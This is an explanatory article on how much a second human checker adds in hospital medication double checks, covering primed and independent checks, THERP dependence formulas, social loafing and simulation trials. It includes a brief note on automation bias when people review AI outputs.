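# How Much Human Checking a Decision Needs: Evidence from Independent Double Checks, Applied to AI Outputs

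## What an independent double check is and what it is meant to do

A double check is a safety procedure in which a second person verifies work before it takes effect. Hospitals use it mostly for medicines, especially high-alert medications, which are drugs that are particularly likely to cause serious harm if given incorrectly, such as intravenous insulin or chemotherapy. Nurses, managers and researchers use the term for several different procedures.

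A nurse has to give a patient 5 units of insulin. The nurse reads the prescription, picks up a vial, draws the insulin into a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm it. The value of the colleague's confirmation depends a good deal on how the nurse asks for it.

In a primed double check, the first person tells the second what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that studies medication errors, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a vial and a syringe and says to a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects 5 units before looking. If the syringe in fact holds 50 units, the colleague may still read the scale as 5, because people tend to see what they expect to see, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

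In an independent double check, two people verify the same work separately, and neither knows the other's result until both have finished. *Independent double checks*, a WA Health poster for hospital staff in Western Australia, describes them as working "alone and apart from each other". For example, a nurse hands a colleague the prescription, the vial and the syringe without naming the drug or the dose. The colleague reads the prescription, identifies the drug, reads the volume off the syringe's scale and decides whether both are correct before the two compare results. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes an English medication safety officer who said nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

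The two nurses might also do the whole check together, which is called a collaborative double check. One reads the prescription aloud while the other looks at the label, then they swap, and the label is read back against the prescription. This check will usually also be primed, since the colleague hears "insulin, 5 units" before looking at the syringe. Nevertheless, when Schwappach, Pfeiffer and Taxis (2016) surveyed 274 oncology nurses for *Medication double-checking procedures in clinical practice*, 54% said the essential characteristic of a double check was checking jointly, and 24% said it was checking independently.

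Finally, the nurse might compare the syringe with the prescription and give the dose without asking anyone else to check it. This is a single check, in which one person verifies the work before it takes effect. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises England's public health service on medicines, expects staff to make this check even when a second person will check afterwards.

Hospital policies often don't specify which of these procedures they require. Halligan and colleagues examined the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Fifty-two policies required the double check to be independent, but only 21 explained how to do an independent check or why independence mattered. The rules for insulin also varied. Some trusts required a second practitioner for every form of it, some let the patient act as second checker for injections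 under the skin, and others required a double check only for insulin from a vial. Truly independent checks are rare on the wards, regardless of the policy.

### Whether the check happened, caught the error or prevented harm

Two signatures beside an insulin dose on a patient's chart show that two people signed, but they may not show what those people looked at. At one of the 16 English trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the second signature was supposed to confirm the right patient, the right drug and the right pump settings, but the nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

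Researchers use "adherence" to mean that staff carry out the check the rules require. It is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, warn that studies often count a recorded second check as adherence, although the record does not show whether the check was independent or even attentive.

Whether a check catches errors is a separate question, measured by the error detection rate, which is the share of errors present that the check catches. If one nurse would catch 70 errors out of 100 and two nurses catch 80, the detection gain from the second nurse is 10 percentage points. On a working ward, nobody knows how many errors there were to catch. Researchers can plant errors in a simulation, so that they know the total. Or they can watch real nurses and compare each dose with the prescription, which lets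 them count the errors that got past the check. These are medication administration errors, meaning doses that staff give in a way that departs from the prescription, the preparation instructions or hospital policy.

Neither figure is a count of injured patients. Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, of which 72% do no harm. A check could therefore catch many errors but prevent little harm, or save lives by catching a few tenfold insulin overdoses. It can also cause harm by making a patient who urgently needs a drug wait while the nurse finds a colleague.

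*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found none that looked at whether double checks changed the harm to patients. It rated three of the studies as good quality, and one of those three measured only how often staff followed the procedure. Across the studies, staff carried out the required check for between 52% and 97% of doses. A high rate shows that staff are following the rule, but it doesn't show that patients are safer.

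### Two accounts of what the second person adds

People have long disagreed about double checks. *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003), a column for Canadian hospital pharmacists, described both sides. Proponents believed that the practice should and would catch errors. Critics thought it ineffective and wasteful, and feared that it gave staff a false sense of security. The two sides differ about what happens between the nurse and the colleague who does the check.

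On the catching account, a second person finds errors the first one misses. The nurse misreads the scale, the colleague reads it correctly, and the patient gets 5 units. ISMP argues that two people who work independently are unlikely to make the same mistake, at least when the mistake is internal to one person, such as a slip in a calculation. It concedes that the argument is weaker when the error has an external source, such as a badly designed label, because the label can mislead both people. This problem is called dependence, meaning the degree to which one checker's missing an error makes the other more likely to miss it too, and it is a key term in the formulas for combining two checks.

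On the reliance account, each person relies on the other, so the check mainly spreads blame and worry between them. The nurse takes a little less care because a colleague is about to look, and the colleague only glances at the syringe because they assume a competent nurse got it right. Psychologists call this social loafing, the drop in a person's performance when they share a task. Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, identified reduced responsibility as one of four problems with the practice, alongside deference to authority, automatic processing and lack of time.

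Sharing blame and worry is different from loafing, though. A nurse can feel relieved that a colleague will look at the syringe and still prepare it with full attention. Halligan and colleagues suggest that this relief may be worth having as emotional support in a frightening job, even if the check does nothing directly for the patient. That would be a reason to keep some double checks, but it isn't the one given in the policy.

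Nurses hold both accounts. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) reports another part of the 2016 survey. In it, 86% of the nurses agreed that redundant human checks can intercept an individual's errors, and 49% agreed that a double check shares responsibility. 95% found it reassuring that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. And 84% agreed that a hospital needs double checks for dangerous drugs because it will otherwise look bad when something goes wrong, a reason that would apply even if the checks caught no errors.

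The catching and reliance accounts can both be true because they concern different quantities. The catching account predicts that two people find more errors than one person working alone, while the loafing form of the reliance account predicts that each person finds fewer errors in a pair than alone. Two nurses can each become somewhat careless and still catch more errors together than either would have caught alone. In a simulation trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, pairs detected more errors overall, but nurses early in their careers did worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone.

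### Why one name for several procedures spoils the evidence

Testing either account requires knowing what the two people did, which studies often don't report. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) argue in *What are we doing when we double check?* that the evidence will stay vague as long as "double check" remains an umbrella term, because nobody can tell what a given study tested.

Under a strict definition, a check is a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag, and a double check is the same comparison performed twice. One nurse who compares the label with the prescription twice has therefore done a double check, and a barcode scanner can do one of the comparisons. Most hospital guidance instead defines a double check by the number of people involved. ISMP and the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, for example, both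 define an independent check as one done by two people.

Pfeiffer and colleagues then exclude two activities that staff commonly count as checking. The first is calculation, because a nurse who works out an infusion rate produces new information, and there is nothing to compare it with until a second figure exists. The second is what they call a plausibility review, in which a professional uses their own knowledge to judge whether the information makes sense. If a doctor mistakenly prescribes 50 units of insulin and the nurse draws up 50, the syringe matches the prescription, so comparing them won't reveal the error, however many people do it. Only someone who knows that 50 units is a strange dose for this patient will catch it.

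Independence means something different for each activity. It works well for a calculation, where the colleague does the sum without seeing the nurse's answer, writes down the result, and only then compares the two figures. A comparison can't be fully independent, because nobody can compare a label with a prescription without reading one of them first, and reading it creates an expectation about the other. A hospital can only weaken that expectation, for example by having staff read the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. Pfeiffer and colleagues think independence hardly matters for a plausibility review, where the reviewer needs quiet, time and knowledge.

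A case in U's column shows that the comparison can fail even when the calculation is independent. A pharmacist correctly calculated that an infant needed 0.068 mL of interferon but typed 0.68 mL into the computer, ten times too much. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068 mL. When he checked the screen, he misread 0.68 as 0.068 because he had just calculated the right dose and expected to see it.

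Pfeiffer and colleagues also support the distinction with observations. For *What do double-check routines actually detect?* (2020), they watched nurses carry out 690 double checks of chemotherapy in three Swiss hospitals and recorded every inconsistency the nurses spotted. The nurses found 28 inconsistencies, in 22 of the checks. Half were mismatches between the drug label and the doctor's order. The nurses found the other half by using their own knowledge, for instance of how long a particular infusion should run. In 21 of the 28 cases, the problem originated in the order itself.

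These figures include only the inconsistencies that nurses caught, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. They also don't show which procedure works better. Nurses who checked separately found 9 inconsistencies in 178 double checks, about 5 per 100, and nurses who checked together found 19 in 512, a little under 4 per 100. But one outpatient unit did not use the collaborative procedure, and the difference may reflect that unit's patients and orders.

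Pfeiffer and colleagues doubt that people can switch easily between mechanical comparison and critical thinking. They cite an experiment in which a checklist question meant to prompt critical thinking failed to help nurses find clinical errors, and they would give plausibility reviews a separate time and place. The observations of the Swiss nurses are slightly at odds with this, since the nurses were evidently doing some of both at once, but nobody recorded how many implausible orders they let through.

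Another proposal is to drop the term "primed" and describe what each procedure does to limit confirmation bias. This is reasonable, since every comparison involves some priming, but researchers still find the term useful for avoidable hints, such as a nurse announcing "5 units". In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to withdraw routine double checks from six English hospital services, and their observers will record primed and independent checks separately. The protocol also introduces a "supported single check", in which a nurse prepares and checks the drug alone but may consult a colleague about one element, such as a difficult calculation.

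A person who approves an AI system's output is also a second checker. If they see the output before working out their own answer, the check is primed. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output or the absence of a warning instead of looking for evidence oneself, may weaken the check further. In interviews for *The views of health guideline developers on the use of automation*, most participants wanted a human to be able to check automated output, often reasoning that humans already check each other's work.

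## The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose nurses prepare 1,000 doses of insulin and get 100 wrong. A first checker who catches 70% of errors misses 30. If a second checker also catches 70% of errors, and those 30 are no harder to spot than the rest, 9 wrong doses reach patients.

The general formula multiplies three numbers. Let p be the share of doses that are wrong before anyone checks them, and let d₁ and d₂ be the two checkers' error detection rates. The share still wrong after both checks is

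p × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

which here is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%. Each term in brackets is a miss rate, the share of errors that a checker lets through. The detection gain from the second checker is (1 − d₁) × d₂, or 21 percentage points in this example. It shrinks as the first checker improves. If the first catches 95%, a second who catches 70% adds only 3.5 points.

Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the two checks are statistically independent, meaning that the second checker is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first one missed it. An independent double check requires the two people to work separately, which removes one reason they might miss the same errors. Other reasons remain, so checks that are independent by the hospital's definition may not be statistically independent.

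ISMP uses a shorter version of the same calculation. One person makes errors in 10% of cases and an independent checker catches 95% of those errors, so the error rate falls to 0.5% (10% × 0.05), or 1 in 200.

The 95% comes from two pharmacy studies. Campbell and colleagues tracked dispensing errors in 1998 and found that an independent double check caught 95% of them, which cut the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. In 2001 Grasha and colleagues planted artificial errors in medication carts and sample orders, and checkers again caught 95%, regardless of their workload or how long they had been on shift. But the ISMP table that lists these studies also includes detection rates from 15% to 100%. Nurses caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors when using a checklist that didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity. At that rate, a double check would reduce an error rate of 10% to 8.5%.

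Another drawback of planted errors is that researchers choose them, so nobody has missed them yet. The second checker on a ward is looking for errors that a colleague made and failed to notice, which are probably harder to spot than average. The d₂ in the formula should be the detection rate for those missed errors.

### Five levels of dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident also need to know how often an operator and the person checking the operator will both fail. Their standard method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version, NUREG/CR-1278, followed in 1983. They call full independence between a person and their checker "most unusual". Complete dependence, in which the checker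 always misses what the first person missed, is also unlikely. They therefore define three levels of dependence between these extremes and give a formula for each.

Let N be the second checker's miss rate when nothing about the first person's work affects the second check. The formulas give the second checker's miss rate for errors that the first person missed. The last two columns of the table follow 1,000 errors through two checkers who each have miss rate N.

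| Dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | N = 0.05 | N = 0.3 | Errors left of 1,000, N = 0.05 | Errors left of 1,000, N = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.098 | 0.335 | 4.9 | 101 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.186 | 0.40 | 9.3 | 120 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 26 | 195 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 300 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the five formulas are a single formula with different values of a, the degree of dependence. The miss rate after a first miss is a + (1 − a) × N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if a share a of the first person's misses always gets past the second person too, and the second person checks the rest with their usual skill.

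Dependence between two checkers increases the errors that get past both by a larger factor when the checkers are more careful. Going from zero to high dependence roughly doubles those errors if each checker misses 30%, and multiplies them by ten if each misses 5%.

Dependence also limits how many errors a second checker can catch. As N approaches zero, the formulas for low, moderate and high dependence approach 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, so the share of doses still wrong can't fall below p × (1 − d₁) × a, however careful the second checker is. Suppose a hospital has a highly dependent pair and trains the second checker until N drops from 5% to 1%. The miss rate after a first miss falls only from 52.5% to 50.5%. If the hospital instead keeps N at 5% and reduces the dependence from high to moderate, the rate falls to 18.6%.

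These formulas change ISMP's result a good deal. With the same 10% error rate and a checker who misses 5% of errors when working independently, 1 in 200 doses would still be wrong. Low dependence raises that from 0.5% to 1%, moderate dependence to 1.9% and high dependence to 5.3%, or about 1 in 19.

### How far to trust the levels

Swain and Guttmann chose the values largely by judgement. They first tried spacing the three middle levels evenly, at about 25%, 50% and 75%. With those values, two tasks that each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail 1 time in 10,000 with zero dependence and 1 time in 400 with low dependence, and they thought that jump was much too large. They settled on 5%, 15% and 50%, which gave answers they found believable, and called these values interim.

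Analysts have used the THERP formulas unchanged for more than forty years. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model, in which analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, but Yang and Park say the field still relies on the THERP formulas.

Yang and Park have started to replace the judgements with measurements. If c is the share of first failures followed by a second failure, the degree of dependence is (c − N)/(1 − N). They applied this formula to student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates are very rough, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. If pairs with no double failures were left out, the estimates also make dependence look stronger than it is. The two actions in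 each pair were successive steps by one operator, so the results don't directly measure a second person's check.

The same formula works for two checkers if we know how often the second checker misses errors when checking alone and how often they miss errors that the first checker missed. Experiments with planted errors can measure both rates for nurses.

Swain and Guttmann describe an older experiment by Harris and Chaney that comes closer to a double check. Workers at an electronics plant inspected the same products repeatedly. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about another 15%. Independent inspections with the same detection rate would have found another 25% and then another 14%. The second inspection fell well short of that, which implies a dependence of roughly 40% under the formula, between moderate and high. Swain and Guttmann suspected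 that inspectors would do worse in ordinary work, because the ones in the experiment knew they were being studied and took it as a challenge.

For routine work in a nuclear plant, they therefore assume that a checker with a written procedure misses 10% of errors and that a second checker misses half of those. Together, the two let through 5% of errors, whereas the independence formula would give 1%. They count no further benefit from a third checker.

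### Why two people miss the same error

ISMP uses "endogenous error" for one person's mental slip and "exogenous error" for a mistake that comes from the surroundings, such as a confusing label or an unclear order. A second person tends to catch endogenous errors but repeat exogenous ones, even if the two people have never spoken.

R. G. Easterling's statistical appendix to Swain and Guttmann's handbook shows how shared conditions can create dependence between people who don't influence each other. Suppose half of all errors involve a clear label, on which each checker misses 10%, and half involve a confusing one, on which each misses 50%. For any given label the two checks are independent, so both checkers miss 1% of the errors with a clear label and 25% of those with a confusing one, which averages 13%. Each checker misses 30% overall, so the independence formula would predict only 9%.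 The second checker misses 43% of what the first one missed, slightly more than THERP's figure for moderate dependence.

Shared information has a similar effect. If a patient's record gives the wrong weight, a nurse and a pharmacist who each calculate the dose from it will get the same wrong answer, even in separate rooms. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a person who takes a shoebox of records to a tax firm. If an expense in the records is wrong but believable, the firm has no way to notice, so its return depends completely on the customer's error. The firm's arithmetic can still be independent of the customer's if the customer prepares a separate return.

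They extend the example to a taxpayer who checks their own return. Adding the same column again from top to bottom is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it from bottom to top is much less dependent, though a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 will probably fool the taxpayer both times. Redoing the arithmetic after 24 hours is essentially a fresh attempt, but if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the taxpayer will probably read it the same way the next day. A check can therefore be independent for one type of error and highly dependent for another, so no single value of a describes it.

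That last problem also arises between two people with the same training. Two nurses who learned the same mistaken rule for converting units will get the same wrong answer even if they work separately. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when the people are alike in training, status and responsibility, and when the two tasks are close together in time and space.

An independent double check is designed to keep the second person from knowing the first person's answer. Hearing "5 units" before looking at the syringe can influence a colleague, but so can watching the first person work. The US Department of Energy (DOE) describes a verifier who watches an operator read a procedure, check a label, operate a component and tick the step off. The verifier will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, although the operator may have misread the label. A verifier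 who comes later and reads the labels without having watched the operator avoids that influence.

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a paper on human checking in hazardous industries, recommends separating the two checks by time and distance and having the second person use different sources of information. Separation helps keep the second checker from knowing the first answer. Using a different source helps catch the wrong weight in the record, because a nurse who weighs the patient again isn't relying on the number that misled the pharmacist.

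Hospitals can also choose the check to suit the error. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second person for confirming the right drug, dose and patient, but thinks a second person at the bedside may be the best safeguard against a wrongly programmed pump or mixed-up infusion lines. In its example, a chemotherapy dose is based on the patient's body surface area. The prescriber calculates the area, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it again, but nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. After so many checks, very few errors in the area would remain for another check to find, but all the errors in the date would remain.

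### When each layer relaxes because the other exists

The formulas so far assume that adding a second checker doesn't change how well the first person works. If people take less care because someone else is also looking, then p rises, or d₁ and d₂ fall, and the check may achieve less than the formulas predict even if the misses are independent.

Sagan (2004) made the best-known case that this can go badly wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce. One reason was social shirking (closely related to social loafing), in which guards become less reliable because they believe others will do the job.

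Sagan gave two other reasons. First, an extra component can bring down the whole system. An additional aircraft engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop but more likely that one will catch fire. Similarly, an extra guard may be an insider who helps the attackers. Second, managers who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

If a checker misses 10% of errors, shirking outweighs the benefit of the check only when the operator's error rate rises more than tenfold. Swain and Guttmann knew of no case where operators made so many more errors when they expected a check that the plant would have been more reliable without the checker, and they called the idea a misconception.

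That reply is weaker when dependence is high. When one person reads out the instructions and checks while the other carries them out, Swain and Guttmann themselves estimate that the checker misses 50% of errors. The operator's error rate would then only have to double to cancel the benefit of the check.

If both people are checkers and both relax, a fairly small drop in their catch rates can also cancel the benefit of the second check. Suppose a nurse catches 70% of errors when checking alone. Two such nurses who miss errors independently will do worse than one working alone only if sharing the task lowers each nurse's catch rate below about 45%. With high dependence between their misses, the threshold is about 58%.

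In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. The simulation assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 55% once there are at least twice as many guards as the site needs. Shirking alone did not make security collapse, but the site needed more guards to reach the same level of security. This also worsened the insider problem, because hiring more guards gave attackers more chances to infiltrate.

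This result doesn't apply directly to checkers. In the simulation, the guards' efforts add up, so two guards at 55% effort still contribute slightly more than one at full effort. If two checkers' detection rates fell in the same proportion, from 70% to 38.5%, together they would catch 62% of errors, fewer than one attentive person would. But the 55% is an assumption, and such a steep fall would be surprising in two nurses checking a dangerous drug.

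Other researchers thought Sagan had overstated or misdescribed the problem. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman accused Sagan of overemphasising the pitfalls, while Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, discussed how extra guards could make each guard either more or less effective. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Some second checkers can't either. For example, a nurse who can read a label but doesn't know the usual dose of a rare drug can't stand in for a pharmacist who does.

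There is some evidence that people relax in this way at work. When Watson and Sides's consultancy reviewed checks at a British nuclear operator, it found that two-person checks had become superficial and habitual, and that staff believed someone else would spot any errors. Operators used to superficial two-person checks also came to think less of the safety-critical ones, especially those meant to be independent. The review didn't compare error rates with and without a second person, so it can't show whether the checks did net harm. Watson and Sides say that in some cases one person performs better than two because of dependence, but they don't give an example.

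Overcompensation may be the more serious risk in a hospital, since it doesn't require anyone on the ward to be careless. Managers who trust the second checker may leave two look-alike vials next to each other in the drug cupboard. This makes the first nurse more likely to pick the wrong drug and the second nurse more likely to miss the error. ISMP warns against using double checks this way, as a quick fix for a system that needs redesigning.

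## Controlled experiments comparing one checker with two

Few experiments have compared checking by one nurse with checking by two using seeded errors, which are known errors that researchers plant in the work. Of the 13 studies reviewed in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, only one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting, and only three explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The March 2026 simulation trial is the first large test of a check designed to be independent.

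### A randomised trial with 82 nurses

The trial recruited 82 nurses from two paediatric hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses. Every pair worked under two conditions. In one, a nurse checked and gave the medicines alone. In the other, both nurses separately checked the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and the set of medicines in each. Since the same nurses did both, the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being equally skilled.

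The nurses gave 1,160 simulated doses, with 640 chances to detect an error. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 17%, but the trial's statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, estimated the improvement at 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 21%. The double check probably helps, but the benefit could be very small.

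The average also hides a large difference between early-career nurses, defined in the trial as those with less than five years of clinical experience, and everyone else.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Early-career | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

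Experienced nurses caught 19 percentage points more of the errors with a double check. Early-career nurses caught 6 points fewer, but the drop was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that double checks make them worse. The interval for this group runs from 14% fewer errors caught to 11% more, which makes a large benefit unlikely. The intervals for the two groups only just touch, which suggests that the difference between them is more than chance.

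Early-career nurses did better alone than experienced ones, which is a little odd. The intervals for the two rates overlap, so there may be no real difference, but part of the experienced nurses' gain could reflect how much they missed when working alone.

To test for social loafing, the researchers compared how many errors nurses caught when checking alone and when acting as the first of two checkers. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checker. At that ratio, a nurse who catches 73% of errors alone would catch about 58% as first checker.

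The trial's explanation is loafing, which is the obvious one, but a junior nurse who is unsure about a dose might also say nothing because a more senior colleague is about to check it. This would look the same as carelessness in the data, but telling the nurse to pay more attention wouldn't fix it.

A drop of that size is enough to cancel the benefit of a second checker. If each nurse would catch 73% of errors alone, and the two nurses' misses are highly dependent, each must catch at least 61% in the pair for the pair to match one nurse alone. If each caught 58%, the pair would catch about 70%, close to the 67% that pairs caught in the trial.

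The double check also took 4.96 minutes longer for each set of medicines (interval 2.10 to 7.83 minutes). If that is elapsed time, the extra staff time is greater, because the check occupies two nurses.

The researchers concluded that independent double checking may be unsuitable as a universal safety strategy, and that hospitals might do better to strengthen single checking and support nurses' clinical judgement. The first conclusion fits the results. The second is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't include nurses trained to check better alone, so it didn't test whether they would match a pair.

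### How dependent the nurses' misses were

The calculation below compares the trial's published detection rates with the theory of dependent checks. It is not part of the trial.

Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of errors. If two nurses working as a pair missed errors independently, the pair would miss 11.4% (0.337 × 0.337), but the pairs actually missed 22.3%.

If the first nurse in a pair misses errors as often as a nurse working alone, then the second nurse missed 22.3 of every 33.7 errors that got past the first, a conditional miss rate of 0.66. THERP's formula for high dependence, (1 + N)/2, gives 0.67. A second nurse unaffected by the first would have caught about two-thirds of the errors the first missed, but these second nurses caught only about one-third.

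The data are too imprecise to confirm such a close match with THERP. The interval for pairs, 72.9% to 81.9%, gives a conditional miss rate from 0.54 to 0.80, and uncertainty about the single-check rate widens that range further. Full independence is much harder to reconcile with the results. Even if the true single-check rate were at the bottom of its interval, 60.9%, two independent nurses would catch 84.7% of errors, still above the top of the interval for pairs.

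Repeating the calculation for experienced nurses gives a conditional miss rate of 0.48, close to the 0.46 from THERP's formula for moderate dependence. For early-career nurses it gives 1.22, which is impossible because a miss rate can't exceed 1. Chance may be partly responsible, but the likelier cause is the assumption that the first nurse does as well in a pair as alone. Replacing that assumption with the 58% implied by the loafing test lowers the early-career figure to 0.79.

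This is also a problem for the overall figure of 0.66, which combines the effects of loafing by the first checker, which leaves more errors for the second to find, and shared blind spots, which are hard-to-see errors that both nurses tend to miss. The pairs' overall result fits either explanation. Loafing could account for it by itself if each nurse's detection rate fell from 66.3% when working alone to 52.8% in a pair and the misses were otherwise independent. Shared blind spots could also account for it with each nurse working just as well as before, because the errors left over would be the difficult ones.

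A hospital might reduce loafing by giving each nurse feedback on their own performance, but feedback does little for an error that neither nurse knows how to recognise.

### Errors that a second nurse also misses

The older simulations are smaller, but they report different types of error separately, which helps with the question of blind spots.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking while they treated a simulated adult patient with sepsis. The scenario included a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug. Double checks caught the dosing error 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checks, and the wrong vial 100% of the time, compared with 54%.

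The second nurse seems to have helped a great deal, and more than she would have if the two nurses' chances of catching an error were independent. In that case, two nurses who each catch 9% of dosing errors would together catch 17%, and two who each catch 54% of wrong vials would catch 79%. Perhaps nurses who talk to each other find errors that neither would find alone. But if the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 21 pairs, so the dosing-error rates of 9% and 33% represent two pairs and seven pairs. ISMP describes the advantage as significant for the wrong vial and less pronounced for the dose. In *Medication errors may be reduced by double-checking method*, a commentary on the trial, Berdot and Sabatier called for new studies with more statistical power.

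There is stronger evidence that detection depends heavily on the type of error. A nurse working alone was six times as likely to catch the wrong vial as the wrong dose. Nurses still missed the wrong dose in two-thirds of the double checks, even though they worked in emergency and intensive care, where dangerous drugs are routine.

ISMP also lists a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, which shows the same thing in more detail. An actor played the first nurse and programmed the infusion pumps, and ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit did the second check, so the study didn't compare one nurse with two. The nurses worked in a laboratory with one-way mirrors, where two actors and a mannequin played patients and the actors regularly interrupted the nurses. Each nurse checked 14 pumps, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one.

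The new checklist included a specific item for comparing the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the drug label. The old checklist had an instruction at the top to check the armband, but the researchers had observed that nurses on the unit didn't routinely do it. Nurses caught 16 of 20 wrong-patient errors (80%) with the new checklist and 3 of 20 (15%) with the old one.

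That is a gain of 65 percentage points from changing a form, far more than the 11 points the 2026 trial found from adding a second nurse. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the nurses hadn't been looking at the armbands and a line on the form made them look. Still, it suggests that a hospital should find out whether its checkers are looking in the right place before it adds more checkers.

The nurses caught between 80% and 90% of wrong pump settings with either checklist. They caught only 45% of mismatches between the drug label and the doctor's order with the old checklist and 60% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both checklists included an instruction to compare the label with the order but didn't list which details to compare.

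They caught none of the clinical decision errors, where every document agreed but the treatment was wrong for the patient. The new checklist included a reminder meant to help catch these errors ("STOP! Knowing all you know, does this order make sense to you?"), but it made no difference. Finding such errors requires reviewing whether the order is plausible for the patient, because comparing documents that agree won't reveal them.

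White's team also tried to make the check more independent. They had noticed that nurses looked back and forth between the label, the prescription and the pump, so the nurses already knew what the pump should show before they read it. The new checklist followed the sequence of the pump's screens, so that a nurse would write down the settings before seeing the prescription. Nurses were no better at detecting wrong settings with it. The researchers decided afterwards that they had only moved the bias, because a nurse who has just written down the pump's settings may expect to find the same numbers on the prescription.

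Easterling's calculation with clear and confusing labels can be repeated with White's results. If errors came in equal numbers from the four types, and two nurses each had the new checklist's detection rates (80% for pump settings, 80% for patient identity, 60% for mismatches and 0% for clinical decisions), each nurse alone would catch 55% of all the errors. If their misses were independent within each type, the pair would catch 69%, whereas applying the independence formula to the average would predict 80%. The second nurse would miss 69% of the errors the first missed. In THERP's terms this is a dependence of 0.43, a little below the high level of 0.5, even though the calculation assumes no loafing.

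A mixture of easy and nearly impossible errors could therefore produce most of the shortfall in the 2026 trial, without much loafing. The loafing test suggests that early-career nurses did loaf, but the experienced nurses showed lower dependence, and blind spots alone could explain their shortfall.

In a simulation with children's nurses, double checking came closer to the result expected from two independent checks. Alsulami (2013), in *Medication Errors in Children*, studied double checking at a British children's hospital. In the simulation, 21 nurses prepared and gave medicines to two "patients" alone and to two more with a colleague. The researchers hid one to three problems in each case, such as a prescribing error or a drug the child should not have had. Single checks found 49 of 76 problems (64%). Double checks found 37 of 42 (88%), and two nurses working independently, each with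 a 64% chance of finding a problem, would be expected to find 87%.

The double-check condition had only 42 problems, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, a range that includes the 76% that high dependence would predict. Both procedures took a similar amount of time, unlike in the 2026 trial. The nurses in Alsulami's simulation also made errors of their own while preparing or giving the drugs, but these were too few to compare, with four during single checks and one during double checks.

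### Whether people relax when a colleague also checks

Psychologists first measured social loafing in simple physical tasks, finding that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews this research and reports that people loaf more when nobody can identify what each person contributed, when a colleague is good at the task, and when their own work only duplicates someone else's. A routine double check by two competent nurses fits this description quite well.

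Working with others can also make people try harder. They may want to outdo a colleague or make up for one who is performing badly.

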